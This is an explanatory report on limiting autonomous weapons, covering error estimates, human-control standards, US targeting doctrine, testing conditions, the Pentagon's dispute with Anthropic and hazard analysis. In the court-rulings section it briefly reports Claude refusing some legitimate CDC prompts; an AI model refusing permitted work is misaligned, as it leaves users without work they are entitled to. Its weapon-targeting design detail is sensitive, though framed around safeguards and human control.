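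Launching many munitions together is riskier than adding up the risks of the individual flights suggests, because they all run the same software. A software flaw that mistakes a truck for a launcher can repeat that error in all 50 munitions within minutes, whereas a soldier who misidentifies the truck makes the error once. A commander can guard against this by releasing the munitions in stages. The unit launches five and checks what they hit before the commander approves the next ten. This is slower, and an enemy who sees the first attack can move the remaining launchers, so a commander would have to weigh the loss of surprise against the chance to catch a shared fault.

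### Calculating the effect of the limits

A simple formula shows how area, time and number affect the expected mistakes. For the example munition, the objects most at risk are heavy civilian trucks:

Expected false identifications per flight = (truck density × area + arrival rate × time) × chance of being observed × false-identification rate

The bracket gives the number of trucks in the area during the search, counting those present at the start and those that arrive later. The munition observes only some of them and misidentifies a small share of those it observes.

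In the illustrative base case, an area of 20 square kilometres has 0.5 trucks per square kilometre and no arrivals, so there are 10 trucks. The munition has a 0.8 chance of observing each one, so it observes 8 on average. At a false-identification rate of 1 percent, the expected number of false identifications is 0.08 per flight, or about one in every 12 or 13 flights. The table gives the results for a smaller area, for a road that brings in 12 trucks an hour during the 30 minutes, and for 50 munitions with separate areas.

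| Illustrative case | Trucks in the area | Expected false identifications, one flight | Expected false identifications, 50 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km², no arrivals | 10 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 5 km², no arrivals | 2.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 20 km², 12 arrivals an hour | 16 | 0.128 | 6.4 |
| 5 km², 12 arrivals an hour | 8.5 | 0.068 | 3.4 |

The arriving trucks add 0.048 expected errors per flight, whatever the size of the area. Cutting the area from 20 to 5 square kilometres therefore reduces the expected errors by three quarters when nothing moves, but by a little less than half when a busy road crosses it. Near such a road, shortening the search or drawing the boundary to exclude the road reduces errors more than shrinking the area does.

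A smaller area helps only if the commander has some reason to search there. A commander who knows only that a launcher is somewhere in the 20 square kilometres could divide them into four areas of 5 and send a munition to each, but four flights with 0.02 expected errors each would still total 0.08. The total falls if better reconnaissance shows which quarter the launcher is in, because the commander can then search only that quarter.

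Officials can also set the limits by starting from the number of errors they are willing to accept. If they accept 0.05 errors per flight and no trucks arrive during the search, the largest permissible area is 12.5 square kilometres. If 12 trucks arrive an hour, arrivals alone add 0.048 errors over 30 minutes, which leaves room for only half a square kilometre, so the search has to be shorter. In 10 minutes, two trucks would arrive, adding 0.016, and the munition could cover about 6.7 square kilometres at the pace of the base case. An area of 6.5 square kilometres would bring the total to 0.042.

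These results depend on several assumptions:

- The average density holds for this area on this day. If the trucks cluster at a depot, the average for the district will be badly wrong.
- The munition has the same chance of observing every truck. In practice it would probably miss more of those that arrive near the end, so the 0.048 is likely to be somewhat high.
- Each truck counts as one observation. If the munition looks at the same truck five times and makes a fresh judgment each time, the truck runs a greater risk than 1 percent.
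- The 1 percent applies in the conditions of the mission, and testers have carried out enough trials to support it.
- The 50 munitions search separate areas. If they all searched the same one, they would observe the same 10 trucks again and again.

The expected number of errors also differs from the probability of at least one. If the errors are independent, a single flight in the base case has a 7.7 percent chance of at least one false identification, and 50 flights have a 98 percent chance. Over areas of 5 square kilometres, the chance for 50 flights is still 63 percent. If the errors come from a shared flaw, the base-case average remains 4, but many missions have no errors and a few have a dozen or more.

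A false identification becomes a wrongful attack only if the munition acts on it. Each flight can end in at most one attack, and the munition may find a real launcher first, so the expected number of trucks hit is lower than the formula's result. The formula is useful as a cautious estimate and for comparing different sets of limits.

### Civilians near the target

The formula does not account for people who may be near a launcher that the munition has identified correctly. An attack on a real launcher can still be unlawful if it would cause excessive harm to civilians, for example because the crew has parked beside a block of flats. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would lack the human judgment needed to weigh proportionality. The ICRC (2026) similarly argues in a position paper that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgment about the particular context, and that the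 people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful.

For a weapon that picks its own target, the commander has to assess proportionality in advance for every attack the limits allow. Before launching the example munition, the commander must be satisfied that an attack on any listed vehicle, anywhere in the area and at any time in the 30 minutes, would be proportionate. If attacks would be proportionate in the fields but not in the village, the commander has to exclude the village. A large area makes the assessment harder because the whole area is unacceptable if an attack at any place in it would be disproportionate.

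Restricting use to situations without civilians, which the ICRC's 2021 recommendation gives as an example of a suitable limit, would make the task much easier. Attacks on warships at sea or on a fortified front line whose inhabitants have fled could meet this restriction. Air-defence vehicles often operate well behind the front, where people live and work, so a strict rule would prevent most uses of the example munition. A less strict rule could permit attacks only in areas where a person has reviewed imagery less than an hour old and found no occupied buildings within 200 metres of any place where a launcher could park (the figures are again illustrative). Software may help with the review. Targeting experts told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV in June 2026, that they hoped automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine.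 Maps can identify a building as a school but cannot show whether it is empty.

### What needs fresh approval

Limits fixed before launch will sometimes turn out to be wrong for the situation that the munition meets. For the example munition, an operator should have to give fresh approval before it:

- searches for longer, or in a different area;
- attacks a vehicle that has left the area, even if the munition identified it inside;
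- attacks a type of vehicle that is not on the list;
- continues after reconnaissance has reported civilians or friendly troops in the area.

The operator needs the authority to give this approval. Neither the operator nor the commander can grant the extra 10 minutes if that would take the search past the officials' maximum.

The expert group's December draft applies the same principle to the weapon's own software. A system must not be able to make significant changes to its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last evening of the September talks that it understood the corresponding paragraph of the final report not to preclude autonomous functions within human-authorised parameters, including navigation and self-protection. The example munition may therefore choose its own search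 pattern, but may not enlarge the search area if it finds nothing. Self-protection is harder to classify, because a munition that swerves to avoid gunfire stays within its mission, but one that attacks the gun has in effect added a target to its list.

"Stop or ask" also assumes that the weapon can contact someone. If enemy jamming cuts the data link, the weapon can only stop. The statement of limits should specify that the lack of a reply never counts as approval, so a munition that requests more time and receives no answer must end its search. The December draft accepts this, since it allows a weapon to rely on self-destruction or self-deactivation where nobody can switch it off in time.

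### How much human control is enough

Governments agree that people must answer for the use of autonomous weapons, but disagree about how much control those people need. The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners want "meaningful human control". The expert group's compromise in December was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States has consistently opposed making either of the other two formulas a fixed requirement.

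The campaigners' case rests on responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. A commander who could neither foresee nor prevent an attack on a truck has a good excuse, and if everyone involved has the same excuse, nobody can be held accountable for the deaths. The expert group's text makes commanders responsible in any case, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but assigning blame after an attack doesn't give anyone the means to prevent it.

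Opponents object to a uniform standard more than to human control as such. In the United Nations session that discussed the final report, Russia called human control an important element of compliance with the law but insisted that states should choose its forms and methods. Türkiye understood the report's references to control and human judgment as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct control. Austria replied to such positions in general terms, warning that many different national approaches could undermine the law. Requiring constant control would rule out a ship's close-in gun, but if every state defines control for itself, no one can establish that a state has too little of it.

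In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons. It gave the unacceptable ones five characteristics: they are lethal, no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous so long as they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the law of armed conflict. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the category is nearly empty, since few armies would want a weapon that attacks regardless of the target. The definition of an acceptable system is much more demanding. The example munition attacks only listed vehicles, so it would not be unacceptable if all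 five characteristics are required. However, nobody can suspend it once it loses its data link, so it would not be acceptable either.

None of these formulas tells an engineer what to build. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) tried to make human control more specific by dividing it into five levels:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
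3. A program selects the target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set when the mission was planned or the weapon activated, with no further human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's policy makes levels 1 and 2 the default and permits less control only under specific rules. This reverses the burden of argument in the US approach, which has no default level and requires a programme to show that its chosen level is appropriate. The example munition is at level 4 while its video link works and at level 5 when the link fails. Under the policy, the army would need a rule that justifies each of those levels for this target and this kind of area. For a ship's gun, the speed of incoming missiles is an obvious justification. The munition searches for half an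 hour, so lack of time is a weaker argument, and the army would have to cite jamming as the reason instead. Even at level 4, the supervisor's power to abort counts only if tests show that people can use it in time.

### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US armed forces may be moving towards less human control. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces fire at. The Pentagon has not published the document, which is unclassified, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy and NDTV carried its account. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating each action, and envisions moving towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is level 4 in Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme. A new chapter on the future of targeting adds that the speed of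 warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require US forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems", which would be level 5.

The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas that require unambiguous ethical guidelines, though it does not supply them. It cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area and for complying with the law of war, whatever tools they use. The new edition also has more on reducing civilian harm. It appeared a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, but a Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a review that had taken several years.

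Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. The statement also covers only AI, so an automatic gun with simpler software can select targets without contradicting it.

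The doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon. A munition that selects its own targets still needs approval under Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 text states no preference for more or less autonomy. But the doctrine could influence what the approving officials regard as "appropriate". If commanders are trained to monitor attacks that software initiates, a programme that proposes level 4 will look ordinary, and the army may no longer have to explain why a person could not choose the target. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this happens, because the latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

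### Whether to ban weapons that target people

A restriction to vehicles still leaves open whether some other autonomous weapon should be allowed to attack people. The ICRC objects to weapons that do so for three reasons. It finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violating the law, because they could attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Governments might then use the same weapons in policing, where human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The weapons could also spread to armed groups and criminals. Anews reported a similar warning from the UN human rights office before the November conference.

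The argument about surrender is the most specific to autonomous weapons. Unlike a launcher, a soldier can become legally protected seconds before an attack by raising both hands, dropping a rifle or collapsing from a wound. A sensor would have to recognise gestures that differ from person to person, sometimes in smoke or darkness, and some enemies feign surrender. Human Rights Watch doubts that machines could identify such subtle cues, or communicate with a person well enough to defuse a confrontation. Such communication matters mostly in policing.

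Governments that oppose a ban reply that soldiers make these mistakes too. Frightened or exhausted troops shoot people who are surrendering, and a machine that has no life to protect could hold its fire for longer. Russia told the United Nations meeting that autonomous weapons offer large advantages in reducing harm and that it saw no convincing case for preventive prohibitions. The US similarly argues that automation can improve accuracy. A ban would also rule out some defensive uses, such as a gun that protects a remote outpost from a massed infantry assault in a zone that civilians have left. Because combatants are lawful targets, it can also seem odd to let a weapon destroy a tank with its crew inside but not attack the same crew on foot.

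That last objection misreads the proposed ban, which depends on what triggers the weapon. A tank is recognisable as a military object whoever is inside, whereas detecting a human shape gives little indication of whether that person may be attacked. The argument from accuracy is harder to dismiss, since future software might recognise surrender better than a frightened soldier does. But it requires evidence of how well software recognises wounded and surrendering people in realistic conditions, which accuracy with vehicles does not provide. Until someone produces that evidence, the governing rule that authority should not exceed demonstrated capability leads to the same result as a ban in almost every case. The outpost with no civilians nearby is the best candidate for an exception, but even there the gun would have to stop firing at attackers who surrendered.

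*Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36, argued for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, but stressed that this would not be enough because autonomous weapons raise other urgent concerns. The expert group's draft contained no such ban when the September session began, and Human Rights Watch, which wanted one, was prepared to leave it to later treaty negotiations. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had already judged that states were unlikely to correct this omission soon.

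The ICRC has proposed a ban on weapons that a person's presence sets off. The example munition's target list contains only vehicles, so the ban would not apply to it, even though an attack would probably kill the crew. The ban would still affect the munition's design. Suppose the engineers found that launchers in use usually have people moving around them, and let the software treat warm human figures as evidence that a vehicle is a launcher. People's presence would then help trigger the attack, and the munition would arguably fall under the ban. It would also become more likely to attack a truck while its driver was standing next to it.

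## Setting the limits of capability: operating conditions and known failures

Officials can choose a weapon's limits of authority, but they have to find its limits of capability by measurement. A claim about capability consists of a level of performance and the conditions in which testers measured it. For instance, the estimate of 0.08 false identifications per flight for the example munition is based on a false-identification rate of 1 percent, which might hold over wheat fields in June but not over snow in January.

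### Specifying the operating conditions

The operating conditions are the terrain, weather, clutter, interference and enemy behaviour for which a programme claims a given performance. Engineers call the set an operational design domain. To write it down, the programme first lists every factor that could change what the sensor registers or how the software interprets it.

Season matters for a munition that recognises vehicles with a camera, because snow hides wheels and changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. Viewing angle matters because a camera looking almost straight down cannot see a vehicle's side, where the axles are. Clutter means objects that resemble the target or partly hide it. Jamming can cut off satellite navigation and leave the munition searching the wrong area, but it does not affect the camera.

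For each factor, the programme then records where the weapon met its standard, where it fell short, and where it has not been tested. Known failures and untested conditions need separate columns because they call for different responses. Engineers can try to correct a known failure, while an untested condition may turn out to be harmless. The table does this for the example munition, using illustrative entries. The standard is a detection rate of at least 85 percent with a false-identification rate of no more than 1 percent.

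| Factor | Met the standard | Fell short | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Open farmland | Villages | Forest, towns, freight depots |
| Season | Green crops, bare soil | None | Snow |
| Light and weather | Daylight, visibility above 5 km | Dusk | Night, fog, heavy rain |
| Camera angle below the horizontal | 30 to 60 degrees | Over 60 degrees | Under 30 degrees |
| Traffic | Up to 2 heavy trucks per km² | Trucks parked close together | Over 2 per km² |
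| Decoys | Flat painted copies | Inflatable copies | Heated or moving copies |
| Jamming | Data link lost; satellite navigation lost for up to 5 minutes | Satellite navigation lost for 5 to 10 minutes | Longer losses; false satellite signals |

A mission can satisfy every row and still combine conditions that were never tested together. Suppose testers flew over green crops at all angles from 30 to 60 degrees, but over bare soil only at 45 degrees and above. The entries for season and angle would both be correct, but nobody would know how the munition performs over bare soil at 35 degrees. Seven factors with three levels each produce 2,187 combinations, far more than any programme can fly, so the statement of limits should also list the untested combinations. For the munition, these might include bare soil at angles below 45 degrees, and decoys of any kind while satellite navigation is jammed.

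Combinations on the list are outside the limits unless engineers can explain why one factor does not affect the other. For example, losing the data link does not change the camera image, so testers need not repeat the tests at every angle with the link off.

Commanders can keep a weapon within only some of these ranges. They can check the season, terrain and weather before launch, and the munition can control its own viewing angle, but the enemy chooses the decoys and jamming. If reconnaissance finds inflatable decoy launchers in the search area, the commander has to treat the area as outside the limits. The munition will still encounter decoys if reconnaissance misses them.

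### Measures of performance

Testers measure how well a weapon recognises its targets by using the false-identification rate and the detection rate. The detection rate is the share of permitted targets in the sensor's view that the weapon classifies as permitted targets. Testers calculate both rates from a confusion matrix, a table that compares what each object was with how the software classified it.

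The matrix below covers 125 illustrative flights in which the munition observes a total of 1,000 civilian trucks (8 per flight, the base case's average) and 10 vehicles on its target list.

| | Classified as a listed vehicle | Classified as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Listed vehicle (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Civilian truck (1,000) | 10 | 990 |

The detection rate is 90 percent and the false-identification rate is 1 percent. Overall accuracy, the share of objects the software classified correctly, is 999 out of 1,010, or 98.9 percent. Software that never identified a target would score slightly higher, at 99.0 percent, because it would get all 1,000 trucks right. Accuracy is high in both cases because almost everything the munition observes is a truck.

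Of the 19 objects the munition classified as listed vehicles, 10 were trucks, so more than half of its identifications were wrong. This share depends on how rare the targets are. If the munition had observed 100 listed vehicles among the same 1,000 trucks, it would have made 90 correct identifications and 10 wrong ones. In a test with 100 of each, it would have made 90 correct and one wrong. A supplier could truthfully report that about 99 percent of its software's identifications were correct, yet a commander who sent the munition over a district with many trucks and few listed vehicles would find that most were wrong. The statement of limits should record the two rates separately so that users can combine them with the numbers of targets and trucks they expect.

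A full matrix has a row for each type of object, so it can show when errors are concentrated in one type. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 trucks carry long pipes that look like launch tubes, and 8 of the 10 errors involve those trucks. The false-identification rate is then 8 percent for pipe carriers and about 0.2 percent for the others. On a flight over a pipeline construction site where all 8 trucks carry pipes, the expected number of false identifications rises from 0.08 to 0.64.

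Developers often test recognition software on single images, but limits also need the false-positive rate per object. If the munition acted on a single positive result and the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 1 percent per image would give a 26 percent chance of misidentifying a truck over 30 images.

### The decision threshold

Recognition software usually gives each object a score, often between 0 and 1, and classifies it as a target if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the munition attack fewer trucks and miss more launchers. The next table shows three illustrative settings of the same software, applied to the same 10 listed vehicles and 1,000 trucks.

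| Threshold | Detection rate | False-identification rate | Listed vehicles found (average) | Trucks misidentified (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% | 5% | 9.7 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 1 |

Only the middle setting meets the munition's standard. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 would spare nine trucks but miss two more launchers, which could go on to shoot down aircraft. The officials who approve the weapon should decide whether that trade is worthwhile, rather than leaving it to the developer by default, because it is a military and legal judgment. The statement of limits should then fix the threshold, because changing it changes the munition's limits of capability.

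Both rates must also come from the same threshold setting. A brochure that combined the 97 percent detection rate with the 0.1 percent false-identification rate would describe performance that the weapon does not achieve at any single setting. Better sensors or training can improve both rates at once, but adjusting the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

### Failure outside the training data

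Most modern recognition software learns from labelled examples. A training algorithm adjusts the software until it separates the examples correctly, using whatever features achieve this. Some features, such as the shape of a launch tube, belong to the target, but others may be peculiar to the collection of pictures. If most photographs of launchers were taken on sandy training grounds and most photographs of trucks on roads, the software may learn to associate sand with launchers. It will then do well on further pictures from the same collection and badly on a launcher parked on asphalt.

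The US Air Force met this problem in an experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program performed well on one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for multiple missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90 percent. He attributed the error to the training data.

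The 90 percent was the program's own estimate, so the case does not show that measured accuracy fell from 90 percent to 25. A 2026 article carried by Air Force Times placed the failure in "real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with a changed sensor and angle. His account is also weak evidence because it omits the number of images and the accuracy before the change, and does not separate missed missiles from false identifications. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account does not show which change caused the failure. It does show that a change that may look minor to a planner can ruin a program's performance without lowering its confidence.

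Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator cited in Defense One, calls software "brittle" when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She attributes brittleness to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but armed forces have fewer ways to photograph an adversary's missile launchers from every side, and may have plenty of satellite or drone imagery but little else.

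Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones, which can show a launcher from angles that no one has photographed. But an image generator can reproduce only what its makers know about the launcher. If they are wrong about how hot its engine runs, the software will learn the mistake, and tests that use images from the same generator will not reveal it. Synthetic images can help train the munition, but its operating-conditions table should be based on tests with real vehicles and real sensors wherever the programme can obtain them.

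The software's confidence score is a poor warning that a scene is unlike anything in the training data, because it only measures how well an object fits one known class compared with the others. A typical classifier divides 100 percent among the classes it was trained to recognize. If the munition's software was trained only on "launcher", "radar vehicle" and "civilian truck", a combine harvester may receive 95 percent for "launcher" simply because it looks even less like the other two.

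Engineers can calibrate the scores so that nine in ten objects with a score of 90 percent are targets. They do this by comparing scores with the correct answers on a set of test images, so the correction holds for scenes like those images but may fail in others. Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar weakness, because its examples are limited too. A high threshold therefore gives little protection in unfamiliar conditions. If the Air Force program gave its wrong answers scores of around 90 percent, as Simpson's remark suggests, most would have passed the example munition's threshold of 80 percent.

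For this reason, the statement of limits cannot rely on a drop in the munition's scores to show that the munition has left its operating conditions. People have to check the conditions before launch, or other sensors have to do so in flight.

### Limits declared by a supplier

Armed forces buy much of their software, and the supplier often knows best what went into training it. Some suppliers also restrict how customers may use their products. The Ukrainian drone companies interviewed for the Air Force Times article all said they leave the final decision to strike to a human operator because the risk to civilians would otherwise be too high.

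In the United States, a restriction of this kind led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company. Its main product, Claude, is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and operate other software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

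On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon formally did so on 3 March.

#### Each side's case

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about capability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the company's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Anthropic argued from principle too. It told the court that dropping the restrictions would contradict its deeply held values, and it objected to mass surveillance partly because existing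 law did not account for what AI makes possible. Those arguments are about authority, so better test results would not settle them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarised the Pentagon's central argument as being that the department, and not a private company, must judge which functions its AI tools can safely perform. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during operations and had sought an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If that account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because an urgent operation cannot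 wait for a supplier's permission.

The two sides were closer on immediate plans than on control. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to a report carried by the Maryland radio station WFMD. But two months later, the new joint targeting doctrine raised the possibility that US forces would have to adopt completely autonomous systems.

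#### The court rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The statute in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

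Her order also addressed the fear that Anthropic could interfere with its models. Uncontradicted evidence from Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operations. The government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

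The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that the statute did not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

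The two courts emphasised different kinds of restriction. Lin described the ban on autonomous warfare as purely contractual, and found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model. The difference matters to a weapons programme because a trained refusal can stop software from working, while a contract term does not change how it behaves in flight. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. If targeting software could refuse in a similar way, the statement of limits should list this with the software's other failures.

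Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case. The Pentagon has been replacing Claude, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete for classified work. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also described Anthropic's terms as barring battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader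 than the two restrictions the California court recorded.

#### What a programme should do with a supplier's limit

A contract for "all lawful uses" can permit attacks that the software cannot carry out reliably. Appeals court judge Gregory Katsas touched on this problem in May, when he worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That concern applies to every large language model, so replacing Claude with a competitor's model would not remove it.

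The Pentagon is right that the armed force should make the final decision on a weapon, because it answers for the weapon's use and knows the operation. But a supplier's warning about reliability is evidence, and the programme should record it as a presumed failure until tests in the relevant conditions show otherwise. The supplier must specify the task, the conditions and, if possible, the error rates. "Not for autonomous weapons" is too vague for an engineer to use, partly because, as Just Security noted, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

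Suppliers also need to be willing to give such warnings. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that its ruling would discourage AI developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The ruling concerns restrictions on use, and a company can still report its software's error rates without restricting how the software is used. But a company that fears exclusion may prefer to disclose as little as possible. A programme can guard against this by requiring suppliers to disclose training data and known failures as a condition of purchase.

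Suppose the supplier of the example munition's recognition software discloses that the software was trained on no images of snow, and forbids winter use in the contract. The army may get that clause removed, but snow stays in the "not tested" column until the munition has flown over it.

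## Building the limits into the weapon

Engineers must turn a limit such as "attack nothing outside the assigned area" into something that a circuit or program in the munition can enforce. They start with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the weapon could cause unintended harm. The analysis covers broken parts as well as cases where every part works as designed but the munition still strikes the wrong place.

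### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers often begin with hazards known from similar systems. One list for uncrewed systems, presented to the US defence industry association NDIA, includes lost communications, unsafe returns to base, misidentified targets and an enemy taking control. For the example munition, the engineers would add a strike outside the assigned area.

Several methods can trace such a hazard to its causes. The Department of the Air Force (2026) recommends fault trees to one of its test centres, and suggests system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for hazards in software and control systems.

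STPA examines commands rather than parts. The engineers first map who or what controls each step: the commander chooses the area, the operator loads it, the guidance software starts the dive and the fuze sets off the warhead. They then ask whether each command could cause the hazard if it is given when it should not be, is not given when it should be, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. For example, the command to start the dive is dangerous if the vehicle is outside the area or drives out before impact. Finally, they look for the causes of each dangerous case and write a requirement for each cause. The figures in the table are illustrative.

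| Cause of a strike outside the area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| False satellite signals shift the munition's estimate of its position | Compare the satellite position with an independent estimate, and block attacks if the two differ by more than 50 metres |
| Jamming cuts off satellite signals and the estimate drifts | Block attacks after 5 minutes without signals |
| The operator loads the wrong boundary | Show the loaded boundary on a map, and have a second person confirm it before launch |
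| The vehicle drives out of the area during the dive | Attack only stationary vehicles, and abandon the dive if the vehicle moves off |
| The guidance software commands an attack outside the area | Keep the warhead's firing circuit open unless a separate module confirms that the target is inside |

A search for broken parts would miss the possibility that a moving target crosses the boundary during the weapon's dive. A launcher travelling at 10 metres a second covers 200 metres in a 20-second dive. If it started 150 metres inside the boundary, the margin calculated earlier, it could be 50 metres outside at impact.

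A fault tree works backwards from the unwanted event and shows which failures must occur together to cause it. Suppose the guidance software wrongly commands an attack outside the area in 1 flight in 1,000, and the separate module fails to block such an attack 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 1 flight in a million. But if the software and the module both take their position from the same satellite receiver, false signals can defeat both at once. If that happens in 1 flight in 500, the overall risk is about 1 in 500, or 2,000 times the original estimate. A second navigation source that detected 95 percent of these cases would reduce the risk to about 1 in 10,000. Engineers would therefore reduce the risk more by adding a second navigation source than by making the module ten times more reliable.

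### How the US standard ranks software

The US standard for this work is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, which Directive 3000.09 requires designers to follow. For most hazards, the standard combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability. It treats software differently, on the grounds that the probability of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers instead rank software by the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has over the hardware. This ranking gives a criticality index, in which software rated 1 requires the most work.

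| The software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Acts, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Issues commands that something else must complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
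| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, so any software that can cause the example munition to attack the wrong object belongs in the first column. (The table simplifies the categories, and software that displays urgent safety information can also fall into category 2 or 3.) The standard calls category 1 "autonomous", but it uses the word more narrowly than Directive 3000.09 does, to describe one software function rather than a whole weapon.

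At index 1, a programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 requires the same work except the code analysis. If a programme leaves any index 1 work undone, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask the responsible authority to accept a high risk. Acceptance also requires the formal agreement of a user representative. The standard therefore allows the army to field a munition whose software nobody has fully analysed, provided that someone accepts the risk in writing.

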